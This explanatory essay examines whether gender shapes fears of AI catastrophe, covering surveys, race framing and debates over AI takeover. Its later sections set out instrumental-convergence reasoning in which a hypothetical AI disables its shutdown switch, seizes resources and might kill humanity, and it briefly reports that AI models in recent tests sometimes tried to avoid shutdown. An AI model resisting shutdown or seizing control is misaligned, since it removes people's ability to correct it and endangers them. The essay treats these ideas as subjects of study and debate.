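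For experts, as for the public, there is more evidence on general optimism about AI than on views about extinction. Pew says that female AI experts, like women in general, view AI more negatively than their male counterparts. In its 2025 report on a survey of about 1,000 experts in the United States, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This 27-point gap is much wider than the 11-point gap among the public in 2026. Even so, the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general population, 22% of whom expected a positive effect on society. The questions and dates differed slightly, but working in AI appears to go with more optimism for both sexes.

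Those expert figures make it harder to argue that men in AI are more pessimistic than their female colleagues, but the men could still be more worried about catastrophe in particular. A male researcher might tick "positive" because he thinks AI will probably cure diseases and raise incomes, even if he also sees a 15% chance that it kills everyone. A female colleague who sees no chance of extinction might tick "negative" because she expects more surveillance and discrimination.

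### The white male effect

Risk researchers found a similar pattern for other hazards decades ago. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of how 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans judged environmental dangers to health. White women saw much more risk than white men. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings, and both groups saw more risk than white men did. Researchers call this the white male effect. It counts against a simple biological explanation, because if being male made people see less risk, non-white men should have seen less too. The non-white sample was small, but Melissa Finucane and colleagues found the effect again in 2000 in a national survey that deliberately included more people from ethnic minorities.

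Flynn and colleagues also found that a minority of white men accounted for most of the difference. About 30% of white men rated the risks as very low. They tended to have more education, higher incomes and more conservative politics than other people, and they put more trust in experts and authorities. A minority like this can lower the average for the whole group. Suppose 30% of white men rate a hazard 2 out of 10 and everyone else, including the other white men, rates it 5. White men then average 4.1, although 70% of them gave the same rating as everyone else.

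A lower average level of worry about AI among men does not mean that the typical man is calm. Some men could be dismissive while others are as alarmed as anyone, and the men who give public warnings would come from the second group. Published averages by gender cannot show whether this is so. Researchers would need to see how men's answers are spread out. To test for a white male effect, they would also need to compare white men with other men, because a gap between men and women is not enough to establish one.

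Researchers have offered three main explanations for the effect. Flynn and colleagues emphasised power, suggesting that hazardous technologies may seem less threatening to white men because white men do more than others to create, manage and profit from them. This fits the general gap in attitudes to AI, since men hold most of the jobs in the field. It also suggests that the gap should shrink when the danger is that humans lose control altogether, because the people in charge would lose their power too. The British figures on loss of human agency and the small difference in fear of a machine revolt are consistent with that, but they are only two results, and neither study set out to test the idea.

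A difference in trust might also explain the gap in worry about AI. Finucane and colleagues found that white men were more likely to trust the people who manage technology, and someone who trusts a company's engineers has less reason to fear what they build. If trust is the explanation, the gap should narrow when researchers compare men and women who trust AI companies equally. The prominent men who warn of catastrophe should also trust these companies less than most men do. That fits Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, but it fits less well with men such as Dario Amodei, who run AI companies.

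In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed an explanation based on identity, arguing that people tend to dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens an activity on which their group's standing depends. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, they found that white men who favoured hierarchy and individual self-reliance were especially sceptical about the risks of guns and pollution. On this account the effect comes from values that are more common or more strongly held among white men, and white men with other values should be about as worried as everyone else.

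Evidence on AI and politics only partly fits the identity explanation. As that explanation predicts, YouGov found that Republicans were less concerned than Democrats that a technology would end humanity (37% against 46%). But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in AI that diagnoses illness or drives cars. Conservatism is only a rough proxy for the values Kahan measured, and many conservatives may not see AI as part of their way of life the way some see guns or heavy industry.

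Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are hard for the identity explanation to account for. Both owe their standing to the technology they now call dangerous, so they should have strong reasons to play the danger down. The explanation could cover them by adding that inventors look more important when they describe AI as powerful enough to end the world, but if it fits both experts who warn and experts who reassure, neither group is evidence for it. In any case, Kahan and colleagues were explaining differences between large groups, and two people can differ from their group's average.

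### From the public to the warners

Most people who warn about AI come from mostly male fields, so men can be the majority of them even if women are more likely to be alarmed. Suppose that in a field that is 75% male, women are more likely than men to be alarmed by the same ratio as in Pew's survey (43% to 36%). Men would still make up 72% of those alarmed. In a field that is 94% male, like the sample of highly cited academics, they would make up 93%.

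Women would have to be three times as likely as men to be alarmed to make up half of the alarmed people in the field that is 75% male, and about 16 times as likely in the one that is 94% male. None of the surveys found a difference close to that large. The gender balance among people who warn about AI therefore depends far more on who enters the field and who rises to the top of it than on the difference in worry between men and women.

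Worry may also keep more women than men away from AI. Stephany and Duszynski found that risk perceptions predicted women's use of generative AI better than men's. In their 2024 data, men were 43% of the people who named mental health as a risk, but about 65% of those who also used AI for personal purposes every week. The survey does not prove that worry caused anyone to stay away, and using a chatbot every week is very different from a career in AI research. But if worried women avoid AI while worried men keep using it, most of the worried people who know AI well enough for journalists to call them will be men.

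*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some experts, or those who were already worried may have been more likely to study the subject. The second explanation could produce this pattern even if the arguments had changed nobody's mind.

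## Do men describe AI as a contest more often than women do?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how men and women in similar jobs write about the dangers of AI. The nearest evidence comes from small surveys of AI safety researchers, opinion polls, and older research on nuclear strategists, competitive games and women who led countries.

### Control or coexistence

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that women in the alignment group were less likely than men to see alignment as "fundamentally related to control rather than coexistence". The company called the difference slight, and the finding covers only the alignment researchers, not the effective altruists.

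Very few women took part. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives the share of men as 84% and the ratio of men to women as about nine to one, which implies roughly 105 men and a dozen women. Respondents answered on a five-point scale. If their answers had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the men's and women's averages would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so a slight difference could easily be chance. The survey also asked many other questions, which makes a chance difference on one of them more likely.

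The word "control" is ambiguous too. In AI safety it can refer to a technical approach: monitoring and restricting a system so that it can't do much damage even if its aims are bad. A researcher who chose control over coexistence may have been thinking of monitoring software rather than a struggle for power. The women were also more likely to want alignment to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think it requires a background in a subject such as computer science or mathematics. If more of the women had trained in psychology or philosophy, that could explain all three answers.

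Thinking about AI in terms of control doesn't seem to make people want to race. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Even if everyone in the sample who was not a man supported this, at least half of the men must have too.

A larger dataset comes from MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety research. MATS compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research topic, using data from 719 people who gave their gender when they applied for its summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programme. Men were more interested than women in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, by a wider gap than for any other topic. The widest gap in the other direction was for AI governance. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well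 with one another and with people, and MATS suggested that this matched AE Studio's result.

MATS had 2.6 male applicants for every woman in summer 2024. If the ratio was similar in the winter, the comparison included about 200 women, far more than AE Studio had. But the comparison measured what applicants wanted to study, and a person can choose cooperative AI because she likes game theory. MATS suggested that academic background might explain the differences, since men are about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women are about 60% of those in the humanities. A fairer test would compare men and women with the same degree who applied.

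### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton's "maternal instincts" speech of August 2025 is probably the best-known attempt by someone who fears an AI catastrophe to replace the language of dominance. According to Egan, he criticised "tech bros" for trying to keep humans dominant over submissive AI systems. He argued, roughly, that a clever AI system with goals of its own will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help it achieve its other goals. If it is much smarter than people, it will, in his view, get around their restraints as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He concluded that people need AI that has no wish to harm them. Hinton said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby controlling its mother.

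He also addressed the worry that such an AI might rewrite itself, saying that most AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. He admitted he didn't know how anyone could build this technically.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs World Labs and is a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the next day that this was the wrong framing. Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. In Hinton's model, people are the babies, and a good mother decides where her baby goes and what it eats as well as keeping it safe. Adults might reasonably object to living like that even if the AI loved them.

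Critics could also say the model rests on a stereotype, because it assumes that devotion comes naturally to mothers. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to her baby depends a good deal on her circumstances, including how much help she has. Hinton partly allowed for this by mentioning social pressure as well as instinct. Fathers, grandparents and paid nurses also look after people weaker than themselves, so he could have made the same proposal without referring to mothers. His proposal requires an AI that keeps caring about people's welfare once it is powerful.

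In this exchange a man proposed the caring frame and a woman rejected it, the opposite of what we would expect if men saw AI as a contest and women did not. Another man at the conference, Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, recommended collaborative relationships between humans and AI. That is close to the "coexistence" that AE Studio's female respondents slightly favoured. Three speakers at one conference are weak evidence about men and women in general.

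Hinton's remedy is less combative than his account of the danger. He still expects AI to seek control, the assumption Steven Pinker attributes to male psychology, and thinks it could wipe out humanity. Someone who counted words like "control" and "dominant" in his speech could classify it as contest language even though he was arguing against dominance.

### Beating rivals or slowing down

AI can also be described as the prize in a contest between people. This framing is common in American policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by asserting that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Polls measure how many men and women accept this view, but agreeing with a pollster's statement is different from describing AI as a race unprompted.

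American men care more than women about their country leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 50% of men and 36% of women said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Only 18% of men and 25% of women thought it was not too important or not at all important. Women were also more likely than men to think that China was ahead (41% against 31%), so confidence in an American lead does not explain why they attached less importance to leading.

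Age and party divided people more than gender did. The gap between men and women was 14 points, compared with 20 points between Republicans and Democrats (54% against 34%) and 30 points between people aged 65 and over and people under 30 (56% against 26%). Young men may therefore be less interested in winning the race than older women are.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also reports that men rated American leadership as more important than women did. Among the 2,000 respondents, those more familiar with AI applications rated it as more important, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. Familiarity did not affect how worried people were about China taking the lead. Since men tend to have heard more about AI, some of the gender gap may come from their interest in the technology rather than a taste for rivalry.

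Most men nevertheless prefer caution when asked to choose between careful and rapid AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Women were more likely than men to choose careful development, but majorities of both did.

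The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that campaigns for tighter rules on AI, surveyed 474 men and 533 women who were likely to vote (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). The table shows how the men and women answered five of the questions, two of them about rivals abroad.

| Position | Men | Women | Men not sure | Women not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, not on safety review | 25% | 14% | 9% | 15% |
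| Ban more powerful AI for now, instead of having no regulation | 58% | 68% | 16% | 22% |
| Put strategic advantage over enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate | 72% | 71% | 10% | 14% |
| Restrict exports of AI to China, Russia and other adversaries | 70% | 59% | 13% | 25% |
| Work with other countries on shared safety standards | 62% | 48% | 14% | 24% |

With samples of this size, a difference between men and women has a margin of error of up to about eight points. Men clearly favoured speed more than women did. Women supported a ban more than men did, by ten points. More of the women were Democrats, who favoured a ban more than Republicans did, but this would account for only about two of those points.

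The answers about foreign rivals do not fit the idea that women dislike contests. Men and women were equally likely to put strategic advantage first, though the only alternative was freedom for developers, and some people may have chosen "advantage" because it sounded safer. More men than women supported export restrictions, but only because more women were unsure. Among people with an opinion, 80% of men and 79% of women were in favour. Shared international standards were the most cooperative policy in the table, and men supported them more than women did even when the undecided were left out (72% of men and 63% of women). AIPI's question warned that China might carry on without restrictions, and women may have found that warning more persuasive.

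Many people want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules that could slow it down. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 79% of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, while 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have held both views. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most voters preferred stricter rules even when told that China might take the lead. Neither article reports results separately for men and women. People who talk about a race don't necessarily want anyone to go faster, and some who warn of catastrophe talk about the race because they want to stop it.

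### Carol Cohn among the nuclear strategists

If the language of contest is part of a profession, women who join that profession should pick it up. Carol Cohn, an American scholar, described how this happened to her in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals", a 1987 article in the journal *Signs*. In the summer of 1984 she attended a workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy for college teachers. She then spent about a year at a university centre for defence studies, listening to and talking with the men who worked out how a country might fight or deter a nuclear war.

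Much of what she heard was abstract. Strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and an attack on cities a "countervalue" attack. Lecturers also used sexual terms, speaking of "deep penetration" and comparing the merits of protracted and "spasm" attacks. Other words came from the home and the farm. The missiles stood in silos, and the crews of one submarine called its missile compartment the "Christmas tree farm".

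Cohn was more interested in what the strategists' technical language made hard to discuss than in its sexual imagery, which she did not think explained the arms race. The technical language described what happened to weapons. "Fratricide", for example, meant one warhead destroying another from the same side. Strategists could calculate precisely how many missiles would survive an attack, but they had few words for what the attack would do to a family. They had no ordinary word for peace either. The nearest term was "strategic stability", meaning a balance between arsenals, and a person who said "peace" sounded like a naive activist.

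When she asked her questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she learned the jargon. Its short, racy words were fun to say, and speaking it gave her a feeling of control. As she grew more fluent, she became less frightened of nuclear war. She had arrived as a critic, but she came to think in the strategists' terms and found it harder to express her own values, because she could not use the jargon to ask the questions that had brought her there.

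Cohn's later essay "Wars, Wimps, and Women" (1993) describes a male physicist who was helping to model a nuclear attack. When a change in assumptions reduced the estimated immediate deaths from 36 million to 30 million, his colleagues nodded with approval. He blurted out that they were talking about "only" 30 million human beings. The room went silent and nobody looked at him. He told Cohn that he had felt like a woman. Cohn argued that the profession treated concern for victims as feminine and penalised it in both sexes.

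Cohn's method is limited because she studied one small professional world, mostly through conversations and her own reactions, and did not measure how often men and women used particular terms. Someone else might have spent the same year there and remained just as frightened. Nuclear strategists were also writing about two actual armed rivals, whereas a person who describes AI as an enemy is using a metaphor.

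Still, researchers could test whether her account applies to AI. If people pick up the language from their profession, then men and women in the same company should write about AI in similar ways, and a woman's writing should change after she joins. If gender matters more, the differences between men and women should persist among colleagues who have worked together for years. AE Studio found a slight difference between male and female alignment researchers, which fits the professional explanation a little better, but its sample of a dozen women is too small to settle the question.

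### Experiments on competitiveness

A simpler explanation for any difference in language would be that men enjoy competing more. The economists Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund ran the best-known experiment on this, published in 2007 as "Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?" They put 80 people into groups of two men and two women and gave them five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. In the first round, each correct answer earned 50 cents. The second round was a tournament, in which the best performer in each group earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. Before the third round, each person chose between the two payment schemes.

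An average performer had no financial reason to prefer either scheme, because a one-in-four chance of earning $2 per answer is worth the same as a certain 50 cents. Men and women solved almost the same number of problems, but 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament. Many weak male performers lost money by entering, while many strong female performers stayed out and missed the chance to earn more.

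Niederle and Vesterlund found that men's greater confidence accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap. About 75% of the men and 43% of the women thought they had come first in their group of four, so both sexes were overconfident, men much more so. Attitudes to risk and to learning one's rank explained some more of the gap, and Niederle and Vesterlund attributed the rest to a difference in how much men and women like competing.

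Other economists have since challenged that last step. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv argued in 2019 that researchers measure confidence and risk aversion imprecisely, so controlling for them removes too little of the gap. When they corrected for this in data from Caltech students, risk aversion and overconfidence could explain the whole difference. Roel van Veldhuizen reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with an experiment designed to separate the possible causes. Men choose tournaments more often than women in many experiments, but this may be only because they are more willing to take risks and more confident of winning.

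The gap also depends on the society. In a study published in 2009, Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List used a ball-throwing game to compare two societies. Among the Maasai of Tanzania, who are strongly patriarchal, 50% of men and 26% of women chose to compete. Among the Khasi of north-east India, where property passes through the female line, 39% of men and 54% of women did. The samples were small and the two societies differ in many other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed male taste for competition.

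Women's willingness to compete also depends on the prize. In a 2016 paper on parents in China, Alessandra Cassar, Feven Wordofa and Y. Jane Zhang found that the usual gender gap disappeared when the reward would benefit the participants' children. A mother may turn down a tournament for cash but enter the same one for her child's education. So a woman who thought that AI threatened her children could be as combative about it as a man.

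Even if men like competing more than women do, choosing a tournament in a laboratory is very different from describing AI as a rival species. People who enjoy contests and expect to win them might be especially keen to build AI quickly. That would fit the men in Pew's poll who want their country to lead, but it would not explain why other men want to stop building it. People who dislike gambling might even be more likely to fear an AI takeover.

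The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey do not seem unusually competitive. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. They scored slightly, but not significantly, lower than the general population on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes cooperativeness and compassion. Men tend to score about half a standard deviation lower than women on this trait. If the comparison group was half male, a sample that was 84% male would score about a sixth of a standard deviation lower even if its members were typical for their sex. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who see themselves as altruists may overstate how cooperative they are.

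### Women leaders and war

If men's personalities were the main cause of aggressive policy, countries should fight less when women lead them. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish tested this in "Queens" (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), using 193 European reigns between 1480 and 1913. Queens ruled in just under a fifth of them.

Dube and Harish found that states took part in wars more often under queens than under kings. A simple comparison could mislead, because nobles might have accepted a queen only when they expected peace, so the researchers used accidents of birth. A queen was less likely to succeed a monarch whose first child was a boy, and more likely to succeed a monarch who had a sister. Once the researchers had allowed for things such as the number of royal children, these accidents should have affected the chance of war only by changing who ruled.

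The pattern depended on marriage. Among unmarried rulers, queens were attacked more often than kings, perhaps because neighbours thought them weak. Among married rulers, queens attacked others more often than kings did. Dube and Harish suggest that a queen could put her husband in charge of the army or part of the government, which left her better able to fight, while kings seldom shared power with their wives. In both cases, the rules and expectations around the ruler help explain the wars.

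Hereditary rulers are useful here because they did not have to compete for the job. A modern prime minister has beaten many rivals, so a woman's warlike behavior in that office may reflect how elections select leaders more than how women in general behave. Selection by election can't explain the behavior of a queen who inherited the throne. But early modern queens ruled through male ministers and generals in societies that expected monarchs to fight, so the study doesn't show what would happen if women held most of the other positions too.

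In studies of modern democracies, women leaders are associated with different outcomes than women voters and legislators. In a 2011 study of 22 democracies between 1970 and 2000, Michael Koch and Sarah Fulton found that countries with more women in parliament spent less on defence and were involved in less conflict. Countries with a woman as head of government or defence minister spent more on defence and were involved in more conflict. Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues found in 2020 that democracies became less likely to start disputes after women gained the vote. These patterns suggest that the behaviour of a few women leaders is a poor guide to what women as a group would choose. They don't prove that women's presence reduced conflict, because more peaceful countries may also be quicker to elect women to parliament.

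The tournament experiment suggests how that could happen in AI. If 75% of an AI company's staff were men, and 73% of the men and 35% of the women were willing to compete for the top jobs, men would make up about 86% of the candidates. But the women among the candidates would also have chosen to compete, so those who reached the top might be no less combative than their male colleagues.

### Incentives to race

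People can end up racing even if none of them enjoys it. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to test a model for another year or release it now. For each company, leading alone is worth 4, sharing the lead after both have tested is worth 3, sharing it after both have rushed is worth 2, and falling behind is worth 1. A company that releases now gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome where both test.

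This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, and it does not depend on the gender of the two chief executives. It may help explain why Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman could all favour slower development in September 2026 while running competing companies. A chief executive who slowed down alone would risk losing customers and investors to the other two.

Personality can still matter, because the numbers depend partly on what the chief executives value. Suppose both were so afraid of an accident that they rated a reckless lead at 2 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to test as long as the other did too, so they would need to trust each other. If women in these jobs cared less about leading, as women in Pew's poll did, replacing the men with women could change the result. But the boards and investors who choose chief executives might pick the women who cared most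 about winning, or dismiss those who cared less.

Government jobs create similar pressures. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary under President Biden, told a defence forum in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and could not let it catch up. Her department ran the rules that kept advanced chips out of China, and a man in the same post explaining those rules to defence officials would have been under pressure to say much the same.

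## Does the fear of an AI takeover depend on a male idea of power?

According to the projection argument, people who fear an AI takeover are attributing their own drive for dominance to machines. Those who make this argument often add that the drive is typical of men, or at least of powerful men. People who expect a takeover usually reply that their case never relied on such a drive, because a machine could have practical reasons to take control without one.

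### Versions of the argument

The best-known version of this argument is in Pinker's 2015 essay. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people, he argued, the wish to conquer others came from natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits". Engineers design computers, so even a very intelligent one need not want to conquer anybody. Pinker thought it telling that many technology prophets don't consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule over others. According to Big Think, he has also joked that something highly intelligent with no wish to dominate already exists, and "it's called women".

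Steven Pinker's argument works without the comparison to women. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he attributed the human drive to dominate to the competitiveness of natural selection in general. He compared a well-designed AI to the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals evolved a survival instinct, they argued, whereas AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males fight one another for mates. They took this as a sign that seeking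 dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun has also argued the point without referring to hormones, and ThePrint quotes him as saying that people desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will desire it only "if we hardwire it into them".

Pinker and LeCun mainly make a claim about machines, while other writers concentrate on the men who fear them. Kielos-Marçal wrote that when Elon Musk talks about his fear of AI he is really talking about himself, because male billionaires assume that a superintelligent machine would behave as they would. She blamed a "patriarchal imagination" in which every relationship is one of domination, so AI can only be a servant or a master. In her view, neither picture helps governments deal with surveillance or biased decisions, because a servant would need no regulation and a master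 would have to be banned. She added that women may have invented the first sharpened sticks to gather food, in which case technology did not begin with a weapon.

Pamela McCorduck, a writer who had known some of AI's founders since 1960, thought the men raising the alarm about AI were afraid of losing status. McCorduck (2020), in *Panic and Privilege*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, joked that these privileged white men had always been the smartest on the block and felt threatened by something smarter. She borrowed the film critic Laura Mulvey's term "male gaze", which describes how films present women as passive objects of men's desire. McCorduck suggested that such men were comfortable with AI as an obedient object but frightened of it acting independently.

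Rudra saw a wish to be a hero behind the fear of an AI takeover. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley Park summit, talked more about AI's dangers as his popularity fell. Musk has encouraged comparisons with Iron Man. Nick Bostrom's website has a poem about a tweedy Oxford don who flies off at night in a cape to stop catastrophes.

These motives should have different effects. If men fear AI because they would seize power in its position, the most domineering men should be the most afraid. If they fear losing status, the people who most value being clever should be the most afraid. Someone who wants to be a hero needs a villain but doesn't have to fear it. A survey could compare these explanations by measuring all three traits and fear of a takeover in the same people.

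The Trump administration is a difficult case for the idea that domineering men project their ambitions onto machines. Mother Jones describes the administration's officials as treating AI like a large, dangerous dog that only a masculine owner can control, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. This closely resembles the servant-or-master thinking that Kielos-Marçal criticises, but it makes them confident rather than afraid. Surveys of the public also give her argument little support, since women seem to fear a machine revolt at least as much as men do.

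Some psychological explanations leave gender out. Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that people in the AI industry fear autonomous machines because they cannot face their responsibility for environmental and social damage. Explanations based on ambition, lost status, heroism or guilt can all be made to fit the same speech by Musk, so quoting more of his speeches won't show which one is right.

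Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose parodied the argument in *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a paper they wrote as part of a hoax on academic journals. Its invented author claims that straight white men fear AI will subordinate them as they have subordinated women and minorities. McCorduck's book made a fairly similar suggestion in earnest.

### Pinker's premises

Pinker's version is easier to test because most of it is about machines. The 2015 essay relies on five premises:

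1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it does not determine what those goals are.
2. The human desire to dominate came from natural selection, and testosterone has a lot to do with it.
3. People design AI, so it will not have that desire unless they put it there.
4. An AI with no desire to dominate has no reason to disable its safeguards or take control.
5. AI progresses slowly, and engineers will use common sense to make each version safe.

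If all five premises are true, a takeover is very unlikely, and it makes sense to look for a psychological reason why people expect one. The remark about alpha males offers such a reason, but it cannot support the premises because it depends on the assumption that the people who are afraid are mistaken.

Scott Alexander complained in September 2026 that Pinker had told the public that people fear AI only because they are male, or had promoted others who said so. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the accusation puzzled him. The word "only" is unfair, because most of Pinker's 2015 essay is about other things, but the essay does attribute the fear to male psychology.

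People who expect a takeover agree with Pinker that intelligence does not determine goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom also warned against attributing human motives to machines. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed that an alien would share men's taste in women. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known men who warn about AI, were therefore criticizing other men for projection years before Pinker's essay.

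Bostrom's warning also applies to the suggestion that AI might develop along female lines. He argued that all human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds, in which even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. A woman with no wish to rule anyone still has a human upbringing and, usually, some sympathy for other people, but a machine could lack a man's ambition and have neither. Women show that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, but we can't infer much from this about how likely engineers are to build a machine that cares whether people live.

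The role of testosterone is less certain than Pinker and LeCun suggest. Planet Critical's *I Think Therefore It Is* cites a 2019 review of many studies that found testosterone has only weak causal effects on human aggression. But the argument doesn't depend on testosterone, only on the desire to dominate having an evolutionary history that machines don't share.

It is now harder to be confident that AI will have no desire for power unless someone deliberately builds it in. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about ambition, war and survival, and their designers do not choose every habit the models pick up. An essay in DAME (2023) dismissed the threat of robots that learned from "men who fancied themselves kings" as a distraction, but language models do learn, roughly speaking, from human examples. If the examples matter, a male idea of power could be a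 cause of dangerous behaviour in AI as well as a reason people fear it.

Selection could also give power to the AI systems that seek it. In an interview in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun told Perrigo that the smartest people do not want to dominate others and are not the ones in charge. Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. Similarly, if only a few AI systems sought influence, those few could still gain it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that companies will copy and improve whichever systems compete best, which could favour selfish ones even if nobody intends it.

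Even so, most people who fear a takeover could accept nearly everything Pinker wrote about intelligence and evolution. They mainly dispute his assumption that a machine with no desire for power would have no reason to seek it.

### Paperclips without malice

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented an early form of this reply in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that a system with harmless goals can still do harm unless its designers take great care. He thought almost any advanced system would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from damage and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things as means to those goals. He disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and he pointed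 out that most people file a tax return without having a drive to do so.

The reasoning starts from Pinker's own separation of intelligence and goals. An AI with any goal that requires future work is more likely to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. If someone changes its goal, it will stop working towards the original one, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Money, energy, computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any task, so it has a reason to gather them. People might switch it off, reprogram it or want the same resources. If it is much more capable than they are, its easiest course may be to take control from them.

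Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Kielos-Marçal dates the story to 2014, but Bostrom had used it in a 2003 essay and again in 2012. Suppose a factory gives an AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible in 365 days. It makes a million a day, and there is a 10% chance that the managers will switch it off halfway through the year. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make about 347 million paperclips, which is 90% of 365 million plus 10% of 182.5 million. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it will make 364 million. Disabling the switch produces more paperclips on average whenever the chance of a shutdown is above about 0.55%.

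Taking over a second factory would help even more. If that took ten days, during which the AI made nothing, it could then make two million paperclips a day for 355 days, or 710 million in all.

These calculations do not depend on whether the AI enjoys being in charge. The results would be the same if its goal were to make vaccines or nurse patients, so a gentle purpose does not in itself protect people. Even an AI with the maternal instincts that Geoffrey Hinton proposed would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not look after them afterwards.

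Killing everyone would require much more than disabling a switch. Bostrom argued that the machine would have a reason to do it, because people might threaten its goal and are certainly made of materials it could use. But the machine also has to be powerful enough to succeed. Suppose it has only a 5% chance of disabling the switch, and the managers will shut it down at once if it fails. Trying would then produce about 18 million paperclips on average, far fewer than it would make by cooperating. The same goal can therefore make a weak machine obedient and a powerful one dangerous, which is why Bostrom warned against trusting a machine because it behaves well while cooperation suits it.

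Giving the machine a modest target may not solve the problem. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check again, as long as its goals gave it no reason to stop.

Kielos-Marçal grants that the machines in these stories "don't really intend to kill us". She describes the destruction of humanity as the by-product of a calculation both rational and insane. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that Musk and others imagine AI as a conqueror. She could reply that the machine still resembles a billionaire, because it pursues its aim regardless of the consequences for anyone else. But that would be a complaint about carelessness, and people can be careless without wanting to dominate anybody.

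In a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook after the *Terminator* article appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even with no survival instinct, it would have a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that people would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then, they disagreed largely about what engineers would do. Russell had already criticised people who say we can just switch such machines off, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), for assuming that a superintelligent machine would not anticipate this.

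In 2025 and 2026, AI models sometimes pursued subgoals such as avoiding shutdown. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that in a test Hinton cited, researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs.

### Is the single-minded maximiser a male idea?

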